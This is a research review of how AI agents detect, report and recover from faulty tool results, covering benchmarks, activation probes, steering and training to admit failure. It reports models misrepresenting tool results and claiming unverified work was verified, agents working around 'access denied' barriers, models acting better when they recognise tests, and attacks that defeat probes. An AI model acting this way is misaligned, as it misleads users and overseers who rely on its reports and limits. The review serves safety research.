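|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 5.8% | 27.8% |
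| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 68.0% | 12.0% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% | 8.0% | 14.8% |

These results support Kraishan's conclusion better than Kraishan's own data do, because the errors were meant to be obvious and a second call would have returned the correct value. But they don't show how often the models noticed the errors, because an agent that spotted one, told the user and stopped would still fail, since it could have finished the task by calling the tool again. In one example with a permanent fault, a model recognised that the data were corrupt and passed them to the next tool anyway. The prompts also told agents never to substitute their own knowledge for a tool result, which may have discouraged them from questioning the results.

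Even with the warning, the agents handled silent errors worse than explicit ones. Zhu and colleagues also measured how often an agent that encountered a fault responded correctly, by calling again, switching tools or stopping when nothing else could work. With the warning, the nine models did so for 81.4% of the temporary explicit errors and about 28% of the temporary silent ones. For permanent faults, the rates were 38.1% for explicit errors and about 18% for silent ones.

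Larger models were only slightly better at recovering from faults. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 4.9 points in recovery, compared with 17.9 points in completing tasks that contained no faults. Six models from different developers are too few to establish a trend, since they differ in much besides size.

### Why some warnings work better than others

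Kraishan also tested a one-line warning that told the agent to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what it expected. The warning had no measurable effect. The share of silent errors that Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed, with and without reasoning, went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction to check becomes less effective when the agent is carrying out a plan, whereas Sun and colleagues had asked about a single output.

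That can't be the whole explanation, because ToolMaze's tasks are also long and its warning helped every model. The wording of the instruction may matter more. Kraishan didn't tell the models that the tool might be wrong or what to do if it was. ToolMaze's errors were also easier to spot. Kraishan tested only one instruction on one model family, so another instruction or model might have given a different result.

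Telling an agent what to do next may help more than telling it that something is wrong. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested four models on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with silent errors. The models completed an average of 10.9% of the tasks. The researchers then added a program that checked each tool result against rules derived from normal runs, such as that a certain number is always positive. When a result broke a rule, the program attached a notice that named the problem and listed tools the agent could use to recover. Completion rose to 28.1%.

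In a follow-up on other tasks, a notice without the list of tools worked no better than no notice, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. At least some of the failures in ToolMaze therefore happened because the model couldn't work out how to continue.

The program can catch only errors that break one of its rules. Among errors modelled on real incidents, it flagged 25 of the 30 in structured values, such as an impossible number, but only 6 of the 27 hidden in plausible text.

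### Reasoning models

Kraishan tested a reasoning variant, which works through a problem before it acts, and an instruct variant, which responds directly, from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The reasoning variants detected problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the instruct variants and replanned 10.4 points more often. Recovery rates were about the same, and the 2.4-point difference could easily be chance.

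The Qwen pair accounts for much of this. Its reasoning variant noticed 67.5% of the faults and its instruct variant 84.0%. The difference for Claude was 6.2 points, which was not statistically significant in every analysis. The difference for DeepSeek was 4.0 points, which could be chance. DeepSeek's reasoning model also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and three pairs are too few to show how reasoning models behave in general.

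The Seoul study, which used models from the same Qwen3 family, seems to contradict this finding. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning lowered adoption with all three of their tools. With the smaller code errors, it cut the adoption rate from 52.2% to 39.4% for the 30-billion-parameter model and from 37.9% to 19.2% for the 235-billion-parameter one.

The Seoul study judged adoption by the final answer, while Kraishan's study judged noticing by what the agent wrote after the result. A reasoning model that spots a fault and tries something else without mentioning it would count as not noticing, which would fit the finding of less noticing and more replanning. The Seoul study shows that models can leave such doubts out of their answers. The Qwen models often questioned a false result in their reasoning but adopted it anyway, and across all the models, few answers containing a false value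 warned the user.

The faults also differed. About 71% of Kraishan's faulty runs had explicit errors, so the 9.3 points are weak evidence about silent errors in particular. In the Seoul code task, reasoning also let the model check the tool's result by working out the answer itself, which it can't do for a share price. The larger Qwen model solved 68.8% of the arithmetic problems on its own without reasoning and 91.1% with it, so with reasoning it more often had a correct answer to compare with the tool's.

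Panthi and Abdelfattah's comparison is cleaner because they turned reasoning on and off in the same models. In runs with silent errors, two DeepSeek models completed 27 of 160 with reasoning off and 27 of 160 with up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. More reasoning seems to help when a model can work out the answer itself, but it did not help these models complete tasks where they had to question a result and then find another way to proceed.

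### Errors that persist

In Kraishan's study, the next call returned correct data. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a tool keeps returning bad results, and whether the agent would do better with no results at all. They varied only what the tool returned, keeping the prompt, the available actions and the eight-step limit the same.

In the main test, agents searched a small collection of Wikipedia pages to answer HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one page. The misleading version of the search tool returned paragraphs from the wrong pages. The researchers ran similar tests on FEVER, a set of claims to verify, and on word problems with a calculator whose whole-number results were off by about 10%. HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other scores are percentages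 of correct answers.

| Model and task | Correct results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FEVER | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

Misleading results were worse than none in every case. The failure rate at which a tool stops being worth using depends on how well the model does alone. If the tool is either correct throughout or misleading throughout on each question, these scores imply that Qwen2.5-7B would still gain from searching on HotpotQA unless the tool misled it on more than 56% of the questions. The limit is about 21% for GPT-4o, which already knows more of the answers.

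The researchers interpret the low scores as excessive trust in the tool, but this may not explain GPT-4o's score. It used an average of 7.8 of its eight steps when the results were misleading, so it may often have kept searching until it ran out of steps, possibly because it rejected every page it saw. The calculator test is better evidence of misplaced trust, since a number that is off by 10% looks like a usable answer. However, the test covered only 100 problems and one small model.

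Agents did much better when the bad results stopped. When only the first search returned misleading results, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, close to the 44.8 it scored with correct results throughout.

Expressing doubt did not protect the agents. Qwen2.5-7B failed more often when its first step contained more hedging words. A prompt that warned of unreliable results raised HotpotQA scores by only 1.4 to 5.7 points when between 30% and 70% of the results were bad. An agent that rejects all the bad results still has to answer from what it already knows, and Llama-3.1-8B scored just 2.9 with no results.

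## What a model's activations show about a false result

An agent's answer can leave out problems that the model has detected. In the Seoul study, some models wrote in their reasoning that a tool result was wrong, then reported it without a warning. Researchers can also look for signs of a false result in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token.

### How a probe works

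To train a probe, researchers run the model on examples whose labels they know, such as correct and false tool results. For each example, they save the activations at one layer and one token, which gives a list of a few thousand numbers, z. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, use the standard linear form:

P(wrong | z) = σ(w · z + b)

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight from the list w, then adds up the products and a constant b. The function σ converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred labels by chance, so researchers score it on examples they left out of training.

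A high AUROC shows that the activations differ between correct and false results, but not why. If every false result in the data had a minus sign and no correct result did, a probe that detected minus signs would have an AUROC of 1. A high AUROC also doesn't show that the model uses the difference when it writes its answer, or that the probe would work on other kinds of error.

### Probes on false calculations

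Yang and colleagues trained probes on three models in their code task, in which software multiplied every number in a program's output by a fixed factor. They took the activations at the last token before the model resumed writing after its first tool result. In one group of runs the model accepted correct results, and in the other it accepted false ones, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting that the model was about to reject a result. The training and test sets had no problems in common.

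| Model | Correct results accepted | False results adopted | Probe AUROC | Adoption rate, smaller errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 300 | 711 | 0.997 | 52.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 248 | 736 | 0.993 | 54.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 300 | 236 | 1.000 | 20.4% |

The probes separated the two groups almost perfectly, even though the models used every one of these false results. The models may have detected that the results were false. This is plausible because the problem was in the context and the models could at least estimate the answer. Without a tool, they solved between 65.6% and 85.2% of the problems.

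But the probes may also have used simpler clues, such as a reversed sign, though that can't be the whole explanation because the models rejected most results with a reversed sign. Of the 236 false results that Gemma-4-31B adopted, 184 came from the smaller errors, none of which had a reversed sign.

The type of operation is another clue to whether a result is false. The 300 correct results were split equally among six operations, but 135 of the 184 false results were logarithms or powers, and none were sums or remainders. On these runs, a classifier given only the operation could reach an AUROC of about 0.76, which is well below 1.000 but a fairer baseline than 0.5. Multiplying a rounded number can also leave extra decimal places, which a probe could detect if the software didn't remove them.

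The researchers trained and tested each probe on the same mix of small and large alterations. They didn't test the probes on an unseen kind of alteration, such as swapped digits, and they didn't train any for search results. The near-perfect scores may therefore apply only to numbers altered in the ways used in training.

Yeats and colleagues ran a test of this kind, but on the calls that models write rather than the results they receive. They trained probes on some types of faulty call, such as those with a wrong value or a missing input, and tested them on others, such as calls to a tool that doesn't exist. AUROC was above 0.75 for many of the models, and higher for the larger ones. Probes can therefore learn something more general than one type of error, although the scores were far below those in the Seoul study.

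### A test with facts the model cannot know

A better test of what the Seoul probes detected would use facts that the model cannot know, with false values drawn from the same distribution as the true ones. For example, researchers could fill a database with random balances for 1,000 invented accounts. The tool would return the right balance for half the accounts and another account's balance for the rest. Nothing in the model's weights or context would indicate which results were true, so a probe should score about 0.5 on new accounts. A higher score would suggest a flaw in the experiment.

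The researchers could then multiply the false balances by the factors from the Seoul study. If a probe could now pick out the false ones, it would be detecting traces of the alteration, since the model still couldn't know any of the balances.

They could also repeat the arithmetic task without those traces by having the tool return the correct answer to a different problem of the same type and similar size. If the AUROC stayed near 1, the activations would reflect a mismatch between the problem and the result. This would be good evidence that the model had detected the error, but only for results the model can estimate itself.

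### Changing the activations

A probe can't show whether the information affects what the model does. To test this, Yang and colleagues used activation steering, which changes the activations while the model is running. On 200 problems, they calculated the average difference, d, between a model's activations after false results and after correct ones. They then added a multiple of this difference at three neighbouring layers, from the first tool result onward, on 100 other problems:

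new activations = old activations + α × d

The table shows what happened as the researchers moved the activations towards those for false results. At a strength α of 1, the shift is about as large as the average difference between the activations for false and correct results. The last column shows whether the shift harmed performance with correct results, which a useful method should leave intact.

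| Model | Strength α | False results: adopted | False results: right answer | False results: no usable answer | Correct results: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 58% | 23% | 0% | 100% |
| | 0.25 | 45% | 29% | 0% | 100% |
| | 0.5 | 40% | 18% | 0% | 99% |
| | 1 | 3% | 2% | 38% | 10% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 28% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| | 0.25 | 25% | 7% | 0% | 99% |
| | 0.5 | 29% | 7% | 0% | 95% |
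| | 1 | 23% | 10% | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 46% | 28% | 23% | 100% |
| | 0.25 | 42% | 29% | 27% | 99% |
| | 0.5 | 39% | 28% | 31% | 96% |
| | 1 | 31% | 27% | 41% | 87% |

Only Qwen3-30B improved, and only at the lowest strength. Its accuracy with false results rose by six points, which could be chance on 100 problems. Steering the other way, with α at −0.25, raised its adoption rate from 58% to 86%, so the direction does seem to influence whether this model accepts a result.

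The other two models don't fit this explanation. Gemma-4-31B did better when the researchers steered it towards the activations for correct results. At a strength of −0.5, it solved 36% of the problems with false results, compared with 17% without steering, though it adopted the false results about as often. GPT-OSS-20B adopted fewer false results as the strength increased, but mostly because it more often failed to give a usable answer. A limit of 300 tokens per turn may have contributed to those failures.

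When the change to the activations was applied at full strength, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B lost most of their accuracy even with correct results. A large change can disrupt a model whatever its direction, and the researchers don't report a comparison with changes of the same size in random directions. They also applied the change to every run, whether the result was true or false. Applying it only when a probe flagged a result might do less harm, but they didn't test this.

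### Confident answers from misleading text

The Seoul probes covered only arithmetic. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, studied factual questions, using passages in the prompt instead of tool results. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and had GPT-4.1 mini write misleading passages. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 with a correct one and 15 with a misleading one.

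The researchers calculated uncertainty from the model's logits, the raw scores that it gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Where a₁ to a_K are the K highest logits, the uncertainty at a token is

K / Σ(aₖ + 1)

Higher logits therefore mean lower uncertainty. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B was asked who the US president was without being given a passage, it answered Joe Biden, and the top logit for its first token was 30.62. When it was given a passage in which "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it named him instead, and the top logit rose to 45.28.

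The same thing happened across the dataset. The researchers selected questions that a model mostly got right on its own but mostly got wrong after reading a misleading passage. In all three models, uncertainty fell or stayed low, though it should have risen if they had detected a conflict. In a further test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B was steadier.

These confident errors arose partly because the models had instructions to answer only from the supplied sources. A model could therefore be confident that its answer matched a passage without being confident that the passage was true. The main comparison also used the most certain tokens in each answer, which may include words copied from the passage. Even so, an agent that relied on this measure to detect false search results would miss many of them.

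Zhou and colleagues then tested whether probes could predict which answers were wrong. The table compares the AUROC of a probe on the last token of the answer with those of two direct measures, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the model's own judgement when asked whether its answer was true.

| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9B | Token probability | 0.597 | 0.774 | 0.757 |
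| | Model's judgement | 0.530 | 0.672 | 0.635 |
| | Probe | 0.706 | 0.739 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Token probability | 0.591 | 0.774 | 0.635 |
| | Model's judgement | 0.537 | 0.736 | 0.664 |
| | Probe | 0.794 | 0.812 | 0.703 |
| Gemma3-12B | Token probability | 0.545 | 0.806 | 0.683 |
| | Model's judgement | 0.598 | 0.631 | 0.779 |
| | Probe | 0.728 | 0.810 | 0.834 |

The probe beat both direct measures in eight of the nine comparisons. Its average AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.68 for token probability. A third direct measure, based on logits, is harder to assess because two versions of the paper report different AUROCs for Gemma on TruthfulQA. The extended paper gives 0.489, while the version Zhou and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026 gives 0.790. The higher figure would put the logit measure ahead of the probe on that test.

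All of these comparisons used questions without added passages. They show that probes can detect some errors that come from a model's own lack of knowledge, but they don't show whether probes would catch the confident errors caused by misleading text.

### A built-in warning signal

Yeats and colleagues recommend using probes to help monitor deployed models. A runtime with access to the activations could run a probe after each tool result and raise a warning when the score is high. This adds almost no computation and doesn't depend on the model's output flagging the result as doubtful.

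The usefulness of the warnings depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose it is right 95% of the time, so 50 of every 1,000 results are false, and the probe's scores for true and false results follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.77, a threshold that flags 10% of the correct results would catch about 20 of the 50 false ones and raise 95 false alarms. With the Seoul probe for Qwen3-30B, which has an AUROC of 0.997, a threshold could catch about 47 and raise about 10 false alarms.

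The better figure is unlikely to hold for errors that differ from the training examples. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) used ordinary runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks, to train probes to detect wrong tool calls, then tested the probes on runs that included attacks. For Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.695 on ordinary runs to 0.431, worse than chance, under an attack called system override. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty about the tokens in its call had an AUROC of 0.758 under the same attack.

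This was the worst result among three models and three types of attack, and the same probe scored slightly above 0.7 under the other two attacks. The probes also read only the last layer, while Yeats et al. and Zhou et al. both found that earlier layers usually work better. Even so, the simple measure also had a higher AUROC than the probe on ordinary runs for all three models. Developers should therefore check that a probe beats such measures before relying on it.

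MICE, introduced in *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), also uses activations. It estimates whether a model's tool call is correct before the tool runs. MICE converts the activations at each intermediate layer into a draft of the call and measures how similar each draft is to the final version. A small classifier combines these similarities with the probability the model assigned to the call. If a user asks to remove a file called slash.txt and the model writes a command that would delete the whole file system, MICE may catch the mistake. It can't catch a false temperature from a broken sensor, because it makes its estimate before the temperature arrives.

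Subramani and colleagues tested MICE on three Llama models with 750 requests for 50 tools. On Llama3-8B, MICE scored 0.040 on a version of expected calibration error, compared with 0.184 for the call's raw probability. Recalibrating that probability reduced its error to 0.041, but MICE was better at choosing which calls to make when mistakes carried a moderate penalty. For tools left out of its training, MICE was no better than the recalibrated probability.

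Their rule for using the estimate is that the agent should make a call only when the probability that it is correct exceeds c/(1 + c), where a correct call is worth 1, no call is worth 0 and a wrong call is worth −c. If a wrong call does nine times as much harm as a correct call does good, the threshold is 90%. An agent could use the same rule to decide whether to use a tool result, but it would need a calibrated probability, which a high AUROC doesn't guarantee. About 70% of the examples for the Seoul study's Qwen3-30B probe were false results, so the probe's raw probabilities would be far too pessimistic for a tool that is wrong 5% of the time.

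A probe is most promising when the model can estimate the tool's results and the developer can collect realistic examples of the tool's errors. Even then, the probe's warning should go to the runtime or the user as well as the model, because the model may still use a result after flagging it as possibly wrong.

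## Training models to admit that a tool failed

A model can notice that a tool has failed and still give the user an invented answer. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't, and earlier OpenAI models made up information when a browsing tool was unreliable. Anthropic describes a similar fault, under the heading "Misrepresenting tool results", in the system card (safety report) it published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Developers can try to train models out of this by breaking tools on purpose and rewarding the model for admitting that the tool failed.

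### How OpenAI trained GPT-5

Earlier training may have helped cause the problem. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that a model can learn to be overconfident or to trick a fallible grader, because attempts that appear successful get high scores.

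Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for an answer the grader accepts and 0 for anything else. When a tool fails, the model can admit the failure or invent an answer, which the grader accepts with probability p. Inventing an answer has an expected reward of p and admitting the failure gets 0, so admitting it is never the better choice. If admitting the failure gets a reward of c instead, it is the better choice whenever c is greater than p.

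OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks that were too large or lacked something essential, such as network access. In others, the model needed a tool such as a web browser, but OpenAI had disabled the tool or made it return error codes. In a third group, OpenAI removed important content from the user's request, such as the image a question was about.

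Because OpenAI broke the tools itself, it knew that any answer supposedly based on their results was invented. A grader with this information can reject such answers. Inventing an answer would then almost never be rewarded, so even a small reward for admitting failure should be enough to make admitting it the better option for the model.

OpenAI then compared the model with o3. It counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions to the user.

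| Test | Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | Deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench | Unanswerable questions declined | 44% | 53% |

The drop with broken browsing tools is large, but it can't all be credited to this training, since the two models differ in other ways. The first three tests also closely resemble the training tasks. AbstentionBench, designed by other researchers, resembles them less. It contains questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer, with no indication of the problem. The share of these questions that the model failed to decline fell only from 56% to 47%, a reduction of about a sixth, while deception in the other three tests fell by between 64% and 90%.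 The measures differ, but the results suggest that the model improved most on the kinds of failure it was trained on.

### Why the training works

A trainer can teach a model to admit tool failures only if the trainer knows which runs contain a failure and the model can detect it. Disabling a tool meets both conditions, because the trainer knows the tool is off and the model's context contains an error code or lacks a result.

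An error code is strong evidence that a tool call failed. Suppose a tool fails on 5% of calls, and an error code appears in 90% of the failures and 0.1% of the successful calls. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a call with an error code failed are 0.05 × 0.9 to 0.95 × 0.001, or about 47 to 1. The model needs no knowledge of the subject to reach this conclusion.

Kraishan's study showed that models are already good at spotting signs that a tool has failed, so the training focuses less on detecting the failure than on what the model tells the user afterwards.

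### The risk of giving up too often

A reward for admitting failure can also teach a model to give up on tasks it could have completed. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with mazes, mathematics and Minesweeper. None of these tasks involved tool calls, but the reward had the same structure: 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as declining to answer, and 0 for an error. In theory, a model trained this way should fall back only when its chance of success is below c.

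In practice, the training was unstable. In the maze task, a small neural network could either find its way to a goal or walk to a safe square that was much easier to reach. With c set to 0.4, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms soon produced networks that always went to the safe square. With one of these algorithms, the network almost never went there when the reward was 0.1, but always did at every value tested from 0.3 upwards. Similarly, language models trained on mathematics problems could end up declining every problem.

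This happens because the algorithms learn by comparing attempts that turn out differently. Once nearly every attempt ends in the fallback, there are hardly any successes to learn from, and the updates shrink towards zero. Arora and colleagues changed the quantity that training maximises to

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error)

The logarithm falls steeply as the probability of success approaches zero, so the training keeps pushing the model to solve the task. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious version gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% for a version trained only to succeed. The cautious version's solve rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower, so nearly all of the reduction in wrong answers came from declining problems it would have got wrong.

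When tools are broken, a trainer knows in advance which tasks are impossible, an advantage that Arora and colleagues did not rely on. The trainer can reward admissions only on those tasks and mix in others where the tool works. A model that always gave up would then get no reward on the tasks with working tools. OpenAI's four scores don't show whether GPT-5 gives up too often, because they count only cases in which the model should have admitted a problem.

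### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI later changed how it measured deception, so the 11% for broken browsing tools can't be compared directly with results for later models. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took conversations typical of real ChatGPT use, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. This method better measures how often users encounter deception, but it is less informative about broken tools. If a tool fails in 1% of conversations and the model misreports 11% of those failures, only about one conversation in 900 would contain a misreported failure.

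OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, by this method, GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 in some categories of deception and worse in others. The results suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often, though OpenAI thought removing personal details from the conversations might have caused false positives.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, will misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. The company tested many categories without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the apparent changes may be due to chance. The model still invented results when used as a coding agent inside OpenAI. In one case, a script had been given the expected value of an equation, but the model edited a research draft to say that the equation had been computed and verified, which it knew was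 false.

The same card describes OpenAI's Flaky Tools test, which checked whether a second model could detect misreporting by reading only GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. In the cases the second model missed, GPT-5.6 Sol had recognised that its tools were unavailable. It often treated the failure as temporary, considered speculative workarounds or even planned to be open about the problem, but its final response could still present unverified work as finished. Because these are only the cases the second model missed, they don't show how often this happens, but they show that a model can recognise an explicit error and still fail to report it.

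The next model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often. These ratios don't show how common the failures are, since a tenfold improvement could mean a fall from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses in its products to prevent such behaviour.

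The improvement didn't last into GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short partly in how it reported its work to users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to look for the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

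OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". In a summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI writes that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". "Known" means that the models had detected the obstacles they left out.

These reversals may happen because developers also train models to finish tasks. If most of the training rewards completed tasks, and graders sometimes accept false reports of completion, it can counteract the smaller amount of training that rewards admitting that a tool failed. This would fit the explanation in the GPT-5 card, but OpenAI hasn't shown that it caused the problems in GPT-6.1 or GPT-6.2.

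The tests may also have become less informative. OpenAI reports in its GPT-6.2 summary that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. A missing search tool is fairly easy to recognise as a test, and a model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested would score higher than its ordinary behaviour warrants.

### Training agents to recover

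Admitting failure is the right response only when the agent can't complete the task some other way. PALADIN, a method from 2025, trains agents on execution errors so that they learn to recover, and it raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. As in OpenAI's training, the agent can see that something has gone wrong, so it can learn how to respond to each kind of error.

An agent can sometimes recover from a timeout by calling the tool again, but if its only search tool is switched off, it can't recover and should tell the user. The ToolMaze tests showed that agents have more trouble with the second kind of failure.

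An agent that is too persistent in recovering from errors can also work around an error that was meant to stop it. In another test for the GPT-6 Astra card, agents doing office tasks met barriers, such as an "access denied" error, that they were supposed to respect. GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum reasoning effort, looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. An agent trained only to recover may treat a refusal of access much like a timeout. Training therefore has to include both errors after which the agent should try again and errors after which it should stop.

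OpenAI built this test after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have been trained on it. Astra's lower rate is some evidence that good responses to error messages carry over to new messages and settings, although all of those messages were explicit.

### Whether the training helps with silent errors

When a tool fails silently, the model doesn't get the cue that makes this training work. The trainer can still know that a result is false, because they planted it, but the model receives what looks like a normal result. Whether the model can learn anything from such examples depends on what else is in its context and weights.

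Take a false temperature that the model has no way to check. Suppose the tool is wrong 5% of the time, and the trainer gives a reward of 1 for using a true result or flagging a false one, and 0 otherwise. The model can't tell the two apart, so if it flags a share q of all results, its average reward is

0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.05 × q = 0.95 − 0.9q

The reward is highest when q is zero, so the model learns never to flag anything. If the trainer made more than half of the results false, the model would learn to flag every result. Either way, it would not learn which results were wrong.

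Models can check for many silent errors, such as a negative price or a wrong product of two numbers. Training on explicit errors might help with these if it teaches a general habit of telling the user about problems. When the Qwen models in the Seoul study submitted a number that their reasoning had contradicted, they had already checked it, so a stronger habit of reporting such contradictions could have helped.

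The training could also make a model more likely to trust wrong results that arrive without an error code. If every failure in the training tasks comes with an error code or a missing tool, the model can earn full reward by assuming that the tool worked whenever it sees neither. A trainer could discourage this by including some failures that the model can detect only from the content of the result.

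OpenAI's tests of broken tools can't show which of these effects is larger, because the tools in them fail openly. AbstentionBench is a closer test, since the model has to work out for itself that a question is flawed. GPT-5 did only slightly better than o3 on it, but the benchmark covers flawed questions from users, not false results from tools.

In the Seoul study, GPT-5.4 was one of the four frontier models that adopted roughly half of the plausible false search answers. OpenAI had released it seven months after describing its broken-tools training. If GPT-5.4 had similar training, that training didn't make it reliable at catching silent errors. The training may still have helped, but the study didn't include a version of GPT-5.4 without it.

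To test whether training on explicit failures helps a model catch silent errors, researchers could train one copy of a model on explicit failures and leave a second copy unchanged. They would then give both copies the same silent errors, some checkable and some not, along with an equal number of correct results. If the trained copy warned users about more of the checkable errors without raising more false alarms, the habit of admitting failures would have carried over. If it accepted more of the checkable errors than the unchanged copy did, it would probably have learned to rely on error messages. Neither copy should be able to identify the uncheckable errors. Researchers can also train a model on silent errors directly, since they know which results they have altered.

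## Training for calibrated confidence and for rejecting false results

Training could help with silent errors by teaching a model to state a confidence that matches how often it is right, or to reject false results. Studies from 2026 tried both and had more success teaching calibrated confidence.

### How tools change confidence

In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (January 2026), Xuan and colleagues first measured how tools affect a model's confidence in its wrong answers. They ran Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with a prompt that told it to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning that taught it to use the tool. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions, so lower is better.

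| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Python | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while the interpreter made it less confident in them. Both changes appeared even when the model was prompted, but not trained, to use the tool, so training can't be the whole cause. The model was still poorly calibrated with the interpreter, with about 87% confidence in its wrong answers on AIME 2024. Xuan and colleagues tested each tool on only one kind of question, so the questions may explain part of the difference between the tools.

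They explain the difference by the feedback each tool gives. A code interpreter, one of their verification tools, reports syntax errors, crashes and mismatched data types, so the model often gets a signal when its program is faulty. A search engine, one of their evidence tools, nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The model may then treat the search itself as enough checking, and accept a page as support because it shares words with the question.

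This is plausible, but the pilot didn't test it. If it is right, the interpreter helps because it returns explicit errors. An interpreter that ran normally but returned a wrong number, as in the Seoul study, would give the model no such reason to lower its confidence.

### Two rewards for stated confidence

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model only for correct answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that such a reward ignores confidence, so nothing in it discourages a confident error. Damani and colleagues introduced a reward in 2025, called RLCR, that subtracts a penalty for badly judged confidence. Xuan and colleagues used a general form of it:

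R = 1[correct] − λ(q − 1[correct])²

Here q is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and 1[correct] is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer, weighted by λ, and λ = 1 gives RLCR.

To find the best confidence to state, suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p − λ[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The slope of the expected reward with respect to q is 2λ(p − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it. For any positive λ, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where the model states its true chance of being right.

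Xuan and colleagues also designed a margin-separated reward, which keeps the rewards for correct and wrong answers further apart:

- correct answer: 1 + β1(1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β2q²

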